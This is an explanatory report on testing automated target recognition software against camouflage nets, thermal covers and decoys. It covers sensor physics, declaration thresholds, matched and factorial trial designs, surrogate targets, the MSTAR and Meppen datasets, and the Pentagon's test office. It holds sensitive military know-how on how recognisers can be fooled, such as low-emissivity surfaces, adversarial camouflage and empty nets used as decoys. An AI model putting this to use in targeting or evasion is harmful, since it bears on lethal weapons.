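# Field trials of automated target recognition against camouflage, decoys and concealment

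## How does a machine recognise a target, and how can it be deceived?

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to target classes such as "truck" or "tank", with or without a person confirming the result. Engineers have worked on it for about fifty years, and simple versions now run on small chips aboard cheap drones in Ukraine. Armies that expect to face ATR counter it with much the same tools they have long used against human observers: nets, paint, cut branches, heat-blocking covers and dummy vehicles. To test how well these still work, researchers and armed forces run field trials. They set out real or imitation vehicles, cover some of them, and compare the software's output with a record of what was there.

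The results are easy to misread because a net or a dummy can cause an error by either the recogniser or a person. The recogniser is the trained model inside an ATR system that produces the detections and class labels. The person may be judging that output or watching the same video without software. If a dummy gun draws a strike, both the recogniser and the pilot may have misidentified it, or only the pilot may have.

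### One truck, from sensor to decision

When a drone photographs an army truck parked at the edge of a wood, its camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, very few of which belong to the truck. In the drone images of camouflaged vehicles that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected for *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, the targets filled between 0.014 and 0.031 per cent of the frame. On one of their cameras, which has about five million pixels, that is a patch about 26 to 39 pixels across. The recogniser has to work from that patch and its surroundings.

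The first step is detection, which separates possible targets from the background. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical design for radar images, which Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A quick pre-screening pass discards terrain that plainly holds no targets, a slower discrimination pass separates likely targets from natural clutter, and only what remains is classified. Pre-screening often flags a pixel if x > k × m, where x is the pixel's brightness, m is the average brightness of the area around it, and k is chosen to keep false alarms at a fixed rate. A cover can defeat this rule without making a truck look like a bush or anything else in particular, because it only has to bring x down towards m.

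Classification then attaches a label. Many newer recognisers, including the YOLO family of neural networks that Wang and colleagues used, detect and classify in a single pass. Suppose the output for the truck is a box, the label "truck" and a confidence score of 0.62. A recogniser can give a wrong label a high score, and 0.62 means a 62 per cent chance of being right only if the developers have checked scores against real outcomes and adjusted them to match.

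The system reports a target only if its score exceeds the declaration threshold. Wang and colleagues set a general threshold of 0.1, but their system combined three sensors, and when only one of them had produced a detection, they kept it only if its score exceeded 0.75. The truck, at 0.62, would therefore pass the general threshold but be discarded if only one sensor had detected it. Lowering the threshold finds more real targets but also produces more false reports, and raising it does the opposite. A claim that camouflage "defeated" a recogniser therefore means little without the threshold that the testers used.

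Once the system has declared a target, either a person looks at the box and decides what to do, or the drone's flight computer steers towards the chosen patch of the image for the last stretch of the flight (automatic terminal guidance). *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, draws on interviews with Ukrainian officers and manufacturers. It reports that the range at which drones could recognise a target and lock on to it had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions, though people still decided whether to engage.

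### What the sensors measure

An ordinary camera records shape, colour, texture and shadow from reflected light, and a cover that matches the surroundings in all of these will hide a truck from it. The near infrared, just beyond the visible range, is also mostly reflected light, but living plants reflect it distinctively. A green tarpaulin and a green hedge that look alike to the eye can therefore look quite different in the near infrared. Cut branches match living plants at first but stop matching as they dry. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2011) highlights US Army advice that soldiers should prefer conifer branches to leafy ones, because conifers keep the response of living chlorophyll for longer after cutting.

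Thermal infrared cameras record the heat radiation that surfaces give off, which depends on their temperature and emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how efficiently a surface radiates. The signal is roughly proportional to εT⁴ + (1 − ε)T₀⁴, where ε is the emissivity, T the temperature of the surface in kelvin and T₀ the temperature of the surroundings it reflects. For example, a bare metal plate at 37 °C with an emissivity of 0.2, in surroundings at 7 °C, looks to the camera like an object at about 14 °C. If paint raises the plate's emissivity to around 0.9, it looks like an object at 34 °C.

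This effect appeared in tests by Wang and colleagues, where the infrared recogniser missed a metal tank altogether. They attribute this to the low emissivity of metal, which they give as roughly 0.05 to 0.3. Real military vehicles are normally painted, so the result applies more to bare metal than to tanks. It does show that a hot object doesn't always look bright on a thermal camera, and that a target can disappear from the thermal image without any thermal cover.

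Thermal contrast also changes with the time of day. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999), a field manual for junior leaders, explains that metal equipment generally heats up and cools down faster than natural ground, so a vehicle in the sun looks warmer than its background and may look cooler at night. A thermal blanket that blocks an engine's heat may also leave a patch colder than everything around it. The Cove's *If you emit, you die*, an Australian Army article, warns that such a cold spot can lead an enemy to send more sensors to look.

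Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead sends out radio pulses and builds an image by combining the echoes it collects along the sensor's path, so it can operate at night and through cloud. Metal reflects the pulses strongly. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) explain in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* that the dominant echoes come from features such as corners and flat plates, so a truck appears as a cluster of bright points that looks little like a photograph. According to Zhou and colleagues, even a fairly small change in the viewing angle, or a different configuration of the same vehicle, can change which points dominate.

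If a truck is covered with fresh branches, an ordinary camera may record only foliage, but a thermal camera may still detect the engine and exhaust if the truck has been running. The U.S. Army's 1999 manual warns that light foliage can hide a vehicle completely from view but be totally transparent to an imaging radar, while dense foliage, earth or a masonry wall screens it effectively from radar. The manual also states that very few materials or techniques protect across the whole spectrum. Multispectral nets are meant to provide broader protection by reducing visible, infrared and sometimes radar signatures together.

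Wang and colleagues go further, basing their design on the principle that no camouflage can remove reflected light, heat and polarisation cues (the direction in which light waves vibrate, which differs between smooth man-made surfaces and vegetation) all at once. They did not set out to test this principle, but their results do show the sensors failing in different ways. The infrared recogniser missed the metal tank, while the one using several bands of reflected near-infrared light falsely reported a plastic tank in woodland and a plastic missile vehicle in mixed vegetation. These were all software errors, as no human observers took part in the comparison.

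### Camouflage, concealment and decoys, and the errors they aim at

An object's signature is what it shows to a given sensor, such as its shape and colour, its heat or its radar reflection. Signature management is the control of those signatures through covers, paint, placement, heat control and behaviour. Some of it needs no equipment. For example, a crew can park a tank with its hot engine compartment facing away from the likely position of the enemy's sensors, or put a truck under trees so that the exhaust cools as it rises. DefenseScoop's *Signature management is key tenet of Army's digital transformation* (2023) uses "signature" differently, to mean a unit's emissions in the electromagnetic spectrum. A unit that manages its signature well in that sense, for instance by keeping radio silence, can still be plainly visible to a drone's camera.

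Concealment keeps the object out of the sensor's reach, such as behind a wall, under a roof or in smoke. Camouflage puts material on or over the object to make it harder to find or identify. A decoy is a false target made or placed so that the enemy will mistake it for a real one. The U.S. Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (2010), which replaced the 1999 manual, describes the whole field with five verbs: hide, blend, disguise, disrupt and decoy. These are useful here because each describes a way to cause a particular mistake.

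Hiding and blending are meant to cause a miss, in which the system fails to report a real target. Disguise is meant to cause a wrong classification, as when a canvas frame gives a tank the outline of a lorry and the system labels it "lorry". Disruption breaks up the outline with patches or irregular edges, which can cause a miss if the score falls below the threshold or a wrong classification if the label changes. Decoying is meant to cause a false declaration, in which the system reports a target where there is only a decoy, a confuser or background. A confuser is a real object that is not on the target list but resembles something on it, such as a farmer's truck. Because a confuser can cause a false declaration without anyone intending to deceive the system, not all errors in a trial can be attributed to camouflage.

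Misclassification may help the defender as much as a missed detection. The Army accepts in its doctrine that avoiding detection is not always feasible and that preventing identification is often enough to improve survival. With software, the effect depends on what the operators do with each label. A tank stays on the target list, perhaps lower down, if the recogniser labels it a truck, but not if the recogniser labels it a civilian van.

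According to the U.S. Army's 1999 manual, a decoy needs fidelity, meaning a close match to the real target's signatures across several sensors, and a plausible location. A dummy tank in the middle of a lake would fail on location. A small charcoal fire inside a plywood building makes it more convincing, because occupied buildings give off heat. The manual also warns that an enemy who recognises a decoy as fake will search harder for the real target nearby.

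That warning is based on how people behave. If a recogniser scores a crude decoy below the threshold, it reports nothing, and the search continues unchanged unless a person has noticed the fake. Software also does not necessarily take context into account, so a recogniser that analyses a small patch of the image might well declare the tank in the lake. A decoy for a machine therefore has to reproduce the features that the recogniser relies on, which may be fewer than those a person would check, or different ones.

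False declarations can also lead to misses. If decoys and farm vehicles produce too many of them, the operator will tend to raise the threshold. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the truck that scored 0.62 disappears from the screen, although its crew has done nothing more to hide it.

### Unfamiliar objects

A recogniser learns from training examples, and its performance is hard to predict on data unlike them. Such data is called "out of distribution".

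A recogniser can miss part of a target if its training data contained no examples of that part. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that other developers had trained on civilian pictures, using 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The vehicles included T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, and ordinary cars and vans. In one example the recogniser correctly labelled a tank as a vehicle, but drew its box around the hull and turret and left out the gun. This did not surprise the researchers, because civilian training data such as VisDrone, a collection of drone footage of Chinese cities that they used for further training, contain no tanks from which the model could learn that the barrel is part of the vehicle.

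That slip was harmless, and Liezenga and colleagues asked whether it would matter in the field. The best model scored 29.3 over the whole set on average precision, a summary of detection quality that runs from 0 to 100. On a stricter version of the measure, no model scored above 10 for small objects seen from the air, meaning those less than 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of the truck in the example above. The scores were low partly because boxes like the one without a barrel were marked strictly and partly because the objects had so few pixels, but the researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Nobody in this test was trying to deceive the software, and only trees and rain hid any of the objects.

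Camouflage can also be out of distribution, which complicates any trial. A recogniser trained on pictures of bare trucks may miss a truck under a net because the net hides the truck's edges, in which case a human observer would probably have trouble too. It may also miss the truck when the edges are perfectly visible, because nothing in its training data resembles a truck under a net. A count of misses doesn't distinguish between these causes. New training images can fix the second problem but not the first, because training can't restore a signal that never reached the sensor. Radar recognisers have a similar problem: Zhou and colleagues report that models which do well under standard conditions often do worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor settings change.

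Recognisers can also learn to identify a target by its background. In MSTAR, a US collection from the 1990s that is the standard public test set for radar recognition, the images of a vehicle correlate strongly with the ground behind it. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf point out that recognisers can therefore achieve high rates of "correct" recognition even when the target is absent from the image.

Deliberate attacks exploit the same gap between human and machine. *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, a technical note by Yu and Chopra from the US Army's engineering research centre, reviews earlier work in which changes too subtle for the human eye badly degraded a classifier's performance. Yu and Chopra then altered the appearance of 1/35-scale plastic models of two American vehicles, the M2 Bradley and the M1064 mortar carrier, and photographed them with a smartphone. A neural network classified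 the altered models less well, but these conditions were far from those of a field trial. Patterns computed to mislead a classifier are called adversarial camouflage. Bold dazzle paint on a truck follows a similar idea, although it is obvious to a passer-by.

Software can also find what a person overlooks, partly because sensors can detect polarisation and heat that the naked eye cannot see, and partly because people don't notice everything in view. A Ukrainian serviceman told Radio Svoboda in October 2026 that the operator may not even see a target while the AI picks it out from a kilometre away and marks it with a square (Мартищенко, *«Знайшов – уразив»*, "Found it, hit it"). This is a user's impression, with no count of how often the software marks something that isn't a target. A 2025 CSIS study claims more broadly that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human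 eye. The study draws on interviews with officials and with manufacturers, some of whom make such software, and it also lists difficulty in tracking camouflaged targets among the technology's unsolved problems. These two statements can both be true if they apply to different kinds of cover and different recognisers, but neither is a measurement.

### Cueing, holding a lock and searching

News reports use "AI drone" for systems that do very different jobs, and a decoy has to deceive a different person or machine in each.

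Cueing software goes through drone video or satellite images and marks possible targets for an analyst. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that Delta, the Ukrainian battlefield management system, offers live video with AI analysis, and describes the American Maven Smart System as software built for intelligence and targeting. An analyst who looks closely can reject a false declaration, but a miss is harder to correct because the software gives the analyst no reason to look at that part of the image. A decoy has to fool both the recogniser and the analyst, while a camouflage net may only have to fool the recogniser.

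Lock-holding software follows a target that an operator has chosen. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, the transcript of a public event, a speaker describes the usual hardware as an add-on module, sometimes just a camera and a chip, which helps the operator to recognise objects and lock on to one. The drone can then complete its attack even if jamming cuts the radio link, as 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) reports from the Ukrainian side. The part that holds the lock does not need to recognise the target. It can simply keep a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture, so it will follow a plywood howitzer as well as a steel one, and if the drone hits a decoy, it is because the operator chose the wrong target. The rise in successful strikes from about 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent that CSIS attributes to autonomous navigation is therefore evidence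 of better steering, not of software's ability to tell a truck from a dummy.

Searching software finds and selects the target itself. This comes close to the US definition of an autonomous weapon in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of that directive within 90 days. Sources disagree about how many such weapons are in use, partly because they use terms differently. *Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, says that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The two statements are consistent only if "end-to-end" is the stricter term and also requires the drone to plan its route and choose its method of attack. A drone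 that flies a programmed course and then selects and attacks a target would meet the directive's definition but would not be autonomous end to end.

The evidence for such drones comes mostly from one side of the war. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an interview on a Ukrainian news site, describes a Russian Molniya drone that struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three people. It reports that analysis of the debris showed that an AI system had chosen the target. Wreckage can reveal what software and hardware a drone carried, but it is weaker evidence of how the recogniser labelled the petrol station, or whether it used a label at all. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation by a Ukrainian research group, distinguishes two claims. The first is that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on automatically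 and continue after losing contact with the operator. The second, attributed to Ukrainian intelligence, is that weapons able to search for and choose targets themselves have begun to appear.

Molfar also mentions the scene-matching system that American Tomahawk cruise missiles have carried since the 1980s. It compares the ground below with stored images to work out where the missile is. Reports sometimes confuse this camera-based navigation with target recognition, but a decoy truck beside the route would not affect it.

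Some weapons can switch between piloted and autonomous operation in flight. The Bumblebee, a Swift Beat drone used by Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, has software that helps to pick out a specific target, lock on to it and complete the attack. LB.ua notes that it can work with or without a pilot. If a Bumblebee strikes a dummy, investigators would need the flight log to tell whether the pilot or the recogniser mistook it for a real target, because video of the explosion would not show this.

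## How is a field trial against camouflage and decoys set up?

In a field trial, unlike a strike video, investigators know both what was on the ground and what the recogniser reported. Most of the effort goes into preparation, because later analysis cannot make up for a vague initial claim or a careless layout.

### From a claim to a layout

If a manufacturer advertises a multispectral net that "defeats AI drones", testers have to make the claim more specific before they can test it. They could test, for example, whether a particular recogniser reports a parked army truck on fewer passes when the truck is under the net than when it is bare. They would also specify the drone, its daytime camera and a range of 300 to 1,000 metres, and fix the recogniser's declaration threshold in advance. The claim must also state whether the net should deceive the recogniser, an analyst, or the two together,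 because a net could easily pass one of these tests and fail another. To test the recogniser alone, the testers need only its output. To test the analyst alone, they show the same video without the software's boxes, and to test the two together they add a third run with the boxes on.

Evaluators commonly treat the software as a black box, according to Higdon's US Air Force thesis, *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (2001). They feed in images and count the outputs without examining how the program produced them. This helps a buyer choose between two products, but it is less useful to a camouflage net maker who wants to know why a net failed.

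The testers then place real trucks in the field, along with decoys and confusers such as tractors, buses and farm lorries, because a trial with only real trucks can reveal misses but hardly any false declarations. Where they can't get real enemy equipment, they use surrogate targets, objects that stand in for it. It also helps to include a few sites with no vehicle, one of them a net stretched over poles, because a recogniser may have learned that nets usually have trucks under them. If it reports "truck" as confidently at the empty net as at one covering a truck, it is detecting the net, and defenders could use empty nets as cheap decoys.

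The layout must not let the system identify targets from their surroundings, as the ground behind the vehicles did in the MSTAR radar images. Testers can avoid this by moving objects between runs so that the truck, the decoy and the tractor each spend time in the same clearing. Tyre tracks can cause the same problem. If the real truck drives to its site but soldiers carry the decoy to another, the tracks alone may be enough to tell them apart. Testers should drive a vehicle to every site if they want to test only the decoy. If they want to test the whole deception, they should let the deceiving team decide what tracks to make.

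While the sensor flies, someone has to record the ground truth: what stood where, facing which way and in what state, at each moment. If a crew pulls the net off a target at 9.50 but the log has it in place until 10.00, every correct detection in those ten minutes will be counted as a detection through the net. Higdon warns that inaccurate truth data bias an evaluation, and that checking the data takes a lot of manual inspection. Records therefore often include only the type of target, its state and a general description of the surroundings. It would help to add the target's configuration, its angle to the sensor, the number of pixels on it and how strongly it stands out from the clutter, since any of these may explain why a recogniser succeeded in one image and failed in the next. Ground truth remains a problem, and DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter in the 2025 report of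 the Pentagon's operational test office, recommends investing in tools that combine several sources of data so that testers can reconstruct it on any range.

The drone then flies set routes at set heights, ranges and directions, preferably in random order so that a slow change, such as the rising sun or a tiring crew, doesn't coincide with one particular cover. The testers should keep the raw sensor data as well as the recogniser's boxes, so that they can run a later version of the software, or a panel of human observers, on exactly the same passes. But a replay can't show whether the drone would have circled back for a second look. A minute of video of one truck in one light, at 30 frames per second, contains 1,800 images but is much closer to one independent observation than to 1,800.

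The developer should not see the layout or the test images beforehand. A team that knows about the green net at the north edge of the wood can add similar pictures to its training data, lower the threshold, or submit whichever version of the model does best on green nets. The usual safeguard is to hold back part of the data. Higdon mentions the COMPASE Center at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where "experiment design" meant sorting the Air Force's existing images into categories and sequestering them. The equivalent in a live trial is for the developer to hand over a frozen version of the software for someone else to run. Once the developer has studied the results image by image, the test set is no longer secret, and the next version needs a new one. Human operators should not see the layout beforehand either, because they will look harder at a wood if they know there is a tank in it.

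### The same truck, bare and covered

The trial centers on a matched comparison. The testers record the bare truck, then cover it and record it again in the same place, from the same range and angle, and at the same time of day. If they hold everything else constant, the cover explains any difference.

Matching also gives more precise estimates from small samples. Suppose the recogniser gives the bare truck scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 from four angles, and the netted truck 0.72, 0.58, 0.46 and 0.29 from the same four. On average the net lowers the score by 0.20. If an analyst ignores the angles, the two groups of scores overlap and the standard error of that 0.20 (the usual measure of how far chance might have shifted an average) is about 0.13, so the net might have very little effect. Pairing the scores by angle gives four differences of 0.18, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.21, which hardly vary.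 The standard error is then s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of pairs, which is about 0.01. Higdon recommends pairing by angle for this reason when comparing two algorithms, and the same arithmetic applies to two states of a truck.

The testers can't record the same truck bare and covered at the same moment, so they have to approximate. They can return at the same time the next day and hope for the same weather. They can park two identical trucks side by side, cover one, and swap the net to the other halfway through. Or they can test one truck in the order bare, covered, covered, bare, which cancels out any steady drift in light or temperature. For an ordinary camera, each of these methods is probably good enough if the sky stays much the same.

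Thermal trials need more care because the truck's temperature keeps changing. As a rough rule, a hot object's excess temperature over its surroundings shrinks by a constant proportion each hour. If an engine cover is 30 °C warmer than its surroundings when the driver switches off, and this excess falls to 37 per cent of its value every hour, the cover will be about 11 °C warmer than its surroundings after one hour and 4 °C warmer after two. If the testers film the bare truck straight after it parks and the netted truck two hours later, most of the excess heat would have gone even without the net. They therefore have to log when the engine last ran and for how long. They also need the time since the truck last moved, because driving heats the tyres, brakes and tracks as well as the engine.

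Because of the sun, a vehicle's thermal contrast with the ground can reverse between day and night, so there are usually times around morning and evening when the contrast almost vanishes. A thermal cover tested only at those times will look perfect, because even an uncovered truck would be hard to detect. Wind and rain cool surfaces, and surfaces reflect different amounts of heat from a clear sky than from a cloudy one. A net fresh from a warm store needs time to settle to the air temperature before anyone films it. A report that "the cover reduced thermal detection" is therefore very hard to interpret without the hour, the weather and the engine's history, even if the testers counted the detections correctly.

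Higdon found that ATR evaluators commonly built whole test programmes from matched comparisons, which change only one thing at a time. They started from a baseline, such as a T-72 tank on grass with its turret forward, and collected images from various angles. They then turned the turret by 30 degrees, collected again, and put it back before changing anything else. So they seldom tested the combinations of changes that a sensor encounters in the field. For example, a net in the open and a bare truck beside a hedge might both be easy to find, even if a net beside a hedge is not.

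The alternative is a factorial design, which tests every combination. Three yes-or-no choices (net or no net, hedge or open ground, turret forward or turned) give eight conditions, against four for the one-at-a-time method. Ten such choices give 1,024, which is more than any army will pay for, so testers can run a carefully chosen fraction instead. Running half of the eight conditions takes only four, as many as the one-at-a-time method, but testers estimate each factor's effect from all four instead of only two. They can't separate the net's own effect from the joint effect of hedge and turret, however, so they have to assume that the joint effect is small or run the other half later. Higdon demonstrated the advantages of factorial designs on simulated results because he had no chance to collect new images. His figures for camouflage and for revetments (protective banks around a vehicle)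 therefore illustrate the method and aren't evidence about real nets.

### Fixed covers and free deception teams

In the setup described so far, the camouflage net stays the same throughout the trial, but an enemy would soon change it. Testers have to decide whether the people hiding the targets may learn from the results and adapt.

In a trial with a fixed set of covers, the organisers choose the set beforehand, for example two nets, a thermal blanket, cut branches and three types of decoy, and use it in the same way every time. Another team can repeat the trial a year later or with a different recogniser and get comparable results. The testers can also attribute a fall in detections to a particular cover. But the results apply only to those covers, as the soldiers in the trial put them up. If the set becomes well known, developers will train on it, and later scores will rise even though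 the software is no better at handling anything new.

A free deception team gets materials, a time limit and a goal, such as keeping three trucks undetected until noon. After each run it learns something about the outcome and may change anything before the next. The team might discover that the recogniser misses a truck with a ladder tied across the bonnet, which nobody would have thought to include in a fixed set. This method finds weaknesses better than a fixed set does, and it gives some idea of how quickly a competent opponent would find them. However, it gives a poor estimate of the detection rate, because the trucks differ in many ways from run to run and the team's skill may affect the result more than the camouflage net does.

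How much the team learns between runs also matters. A team that sees the recogniser's boxes and scores can adjust a decoy until the score crosses the threshold, whereas an enemy in the field might see only whether the drone attacked, so a trial with full feedback is closer to a worst case. If the team hears only the analyst's final decision, a success may have come from deceiving the analyst, the software or both, and the organisers need the software's log to find out which.

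The two kinds of trial work well together. The organisers can let the free team look for tricks, then repeat the best one as a matched comparison with fixed materials. It is also worth retesting a few of the original fixed covers on the last day to see whether conditions changed during the trial.

Someone still has to decide how good the decoys should be, and testers can decide badly for unscientific reasons. US missile defence is one example, although it involves warheads in space rather than trucks. In two fly-by tests in 1997 and 1998, the interceptor's sensor could not distinguish a mock warhead from some of the objects accompanying it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group that has long criticised the programme, later intercept tests used decoys that did not look like the warhead and were easy to distinguish. All of these tests used "decoys", so readers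 can learn little about a test's difficulty from that word alone. Using a team that is free to make its own choices and has an interest in winning gives some protection against bad decisions about decoys.

Mock battles are the most realistic kind of trial. In the spring of 1993 the US Army tested its Multispectral Close Combat Decoy operationally at Fort Hunter Liggett in California, using force-on-force engagements with the ratio of losses on the two sides as an outcome. A loss ratio can show whether decoys affect a battle, but not which observer or sensor a decoy deceived, because terrain, tactics and crew skill also affect the ratio. The Pentagon also ran a Joint Camouflage, Concealment and Deception test in the 1990s, which should be a useful precedent, but no primary report of it appears to be public. In 1984 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, had concluded that the Pentagon's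 joint test programme had provided few credible answers.

### When the surrogate is itself a decoy

Few test ranges have working Russian tanks, so most use surrogates: a retired vehicle of a similar shape, a friendly vehicle with panels bolted on, a plywood shell or an inflatable. Plywood shells and inflatables are also standard decoys, which creates a problem that is easy to overlook.

Suppose the developer trains a recogniser on drone pictures of inflatable T-72s labelled "tank". The recogniser learns whatever separates the inflatables from their surroundings, which may include soft edges, a slight sheen and a perfectly even surface, so it learns to classify decoys as tanks. If the testers then put out the same inflatables as "tanks" and count every detection as a success, the recogniser may score very well. In a war, the same detection would be a false declaration, and nothing in the trial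 could reveal that error.

The problem is less serious if the developer trained the recogniser on real tanks and only the testers used inflatables, but the result is still ambiguous. A low score could mean that the recogniser is bad at finding tanks or good at rejecting fakes. A high score shows that it can be deceived, whatever the organisers meant to measure. Inflatable tanks are fairly common in exercises, and one appears in the US Army's Scarlet Dragon series.

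Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on the sensor. A painted canvas shell may be good enough for a camera at a kilometre, but it has no hot engine to show up on a thermal camera, and canvas over a wooden frame produces almost none of a tank's bright points on radar. Before the trial, the testers should measure the surrogate and at least one real vehicle side by side with each sensor they plan to use, and draw conclusions only for the sensors on which the two give similar measurements. They should also label the surrogate "inflatable T-72" rather than "T-72" in the ground truth, so that an analyst can later choose whether to count it as a T-72. They should not use the same type of inflatable as a target on one day and a decoy on another.

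DOT&E's chapter on test resources recommends that, for each enemy system, ranges have enough movable, high-fidelity "surrogate shells" with accurate reflective properties and coatings, along with the camouflage, concealment and decoy items that enemy operators typically use. The recommendation covers only the equipment ranges need to replicate air defences, but it treats the vehicle and its deception as separate items, as a trial must.

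### What MSTAR and Meppen tested

In the 1990s, the designers of the MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) programme deliberately varied the conditions in a large collection of radar images. The programme aimed to improve software that recognises targets by comparing a radar image with predictions from a model of the target, and the designers wanted to know how well this software would work when a vehicle looked different from the reference data. They divided the conditions into standard and extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions, the test images closely resemble the training images. In the version most researchers now use, the training images were taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. Under extended conditions, the test images differ more from the training images, in ways the testers have chosen and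 recorded.

In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explained how each departure changes a radar image and gave synthetic examples. The programme covered the full 360 degrees around the target and a range of downward angles, and varied the squint angle, which is how far ahead or behind the aircraft the radar looks. Articulation means that a part, such as a turret or hatch, has moved, while configuration means that the crew has added or removed something, such as a fuel drum. Obscuration includes blocking by an object in front and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears shifted towards the sensor in the image and may overlap something else. The last category is variation among vehicles of the same type, since two T-72s are seldom identical.

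The categories help developers work out why a recogniser failed. If it works from new angles but fails when the turret turns, its developer can investigate how it handles turret position. MSTAR also included a calibration object called SLICY, a precisely machined block of flat plates, corners and cylinders. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf explain that developers could use it to check that their software worked at all on a simple target with known properties. SLICY avoids the surrogate problem because it was not meant to represent a tank. However, the extended conditions do not test deception. A turned turret and a missing fuel drum are ordinary variations that no opponent chose to defeat the software, so a recogniser could pass all these tests and still accept a good decoy as a real target.

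In a more recent NATO trial with a different purpose, the research group SET-RTG-310 took a large collection of experimental cameras to Meppen in northern Germany. *Disruptive imaging field trial (DRIFT) on computational and compressive imaging systems* (Du Bosq, Nielson and colleagues, 2024) outlines the design. The cameras included single-pixel cameras, which reconstruct a picture from many readings of one detector, and neuromorphic cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole frames. Others counted individual photons, covered a wide area in the infrared, or split light into many narrow bands. The group placed people on foot in front of the cameras, wearing a range of camouflage patterns and holding various two-handed objects, and also flew fixed-wing and rotary-wing drones there.

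The organisers chose these targets to vary in their spatial, temporal and spectral characteristics. A fast drone is hard for a slow camera to capture, and a camouflage pattern that matches foliage in three colours may not match it in a hundred narrow bands. This is a good design for comparing sensors, and the recordings were to serve as the basis for later analysis. But the Meppen trial was set up to assess imaging systems. It did not compare a recogniser with a human observer, and its targets were soldiers and drones, with no netted vehicles or dummy tanks. It therefore provides no proof either way about whether AI can see through vehicle camouflage.

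Other European work also concentrates on materials and sensors. DVIDS, the US military's media service, has shown scientists from NATO and partner countries testing camouflage materials in rural Germany, with the long-term aim of evading hyperspectral cameras, which record many narrow spectral bands. An ongoing project at Belgium's Royal Military Academy is closer to the problem of hidden vehicles. It includes a round-robin test of multispectral nets against ordinary visible and infrared imagers, and it plans to deploy newer multispectral sensors against camouflaged targets in cluttered surroundings. Such trials can measure how much of a target's signature reaches the sensor, but finding out how a recogniser would classify the target requires running one on the recordings.

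### The Pentagon's test office and its Center for Countermeasures

In the United States, the armed services run most of these tests. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether the operational and live-fire tests of programmes under its oversight are adequate, and reports to Congress every year. It also manages the Center for Countermeasures, a joint team with its own equipment that helps test weapons and sensors against measures an enemy might use to defeat them.

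One of the Center's jobs in 2016 came close to the kind of trial this section has described. The Navy fired a JSOW C-1, an air-launched missile, at a stationary target on land, which the Center had surrounded with camouflage nets and infrared smoke to hide it and change its signature. The missile had to acquire, track and hit the target, so the trial tested a machine more than a person. The Navy had recently given the missile the ability to attack moving ships, and wanted to know whether it could still find a fixed target on land under countermeasures. DOT&E described the set-up in its annual report but did not say whether the missile hit. The Center also helped to test another missile, the JAGM, against battlefield smoke and other obscurants, using a tower and captive flight, in which an aircraft carries the guidance section over the range without launching it.

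Testing ways to hide vehicles from automated target recognition was never the Center's main work. In 2016, about 40 per cent of its activity went on urgent requests to test equipment that protects aircraft from missiles, and a combined 22 per cent or so on precision-guided weapons, foreign systems and other field tests. DOT&E's *The Center for Countermeasures (CCM)* shows that by 2019 the Center had dropped precision-guided weapons from its list of standing tasks and added laser weapons. Most of its 45 activities that year concerned aircraft protection, though it may still have tested guided weapons occasionally.

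In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the parent office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ordered an end to its contractor support within a week, in the Department of Defense memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had previously employed 82 civilians and 12 military staff. Hegseth argued that it had taken on redundant functions that the law did not require, and said the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

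The Center survived, at least in name, and DOT&E still lists it on its website as part of its organisation. Hegseth did not mention the Center, but he ordered civilians whom the services employed in the office's "subordinate entities" to return to those services, which could then decide whether to keep their positions. The Center may well have lost staff as a result. It was still working in the 2025 financial year, when, DOT&E reports, it identified a way to imitate enemy lasers that degrade the lidar (laser ranging) of an autonomous Army transport vehicle, for use in a coming test. That test also concerns whether an opponent can mislead a machine's sensors, though here the sensors are used for driving, not for finding targets.

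The effect on oversight is clearer. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), DOT&E shortened the list of programmes it oversees in 2025, for several reasons. GAO also asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of classified programmes and those on the middle tier, a faster acquisition route. Recognition software could plausibly come from either kind of programme. GAO reported that DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload as of June 2026.

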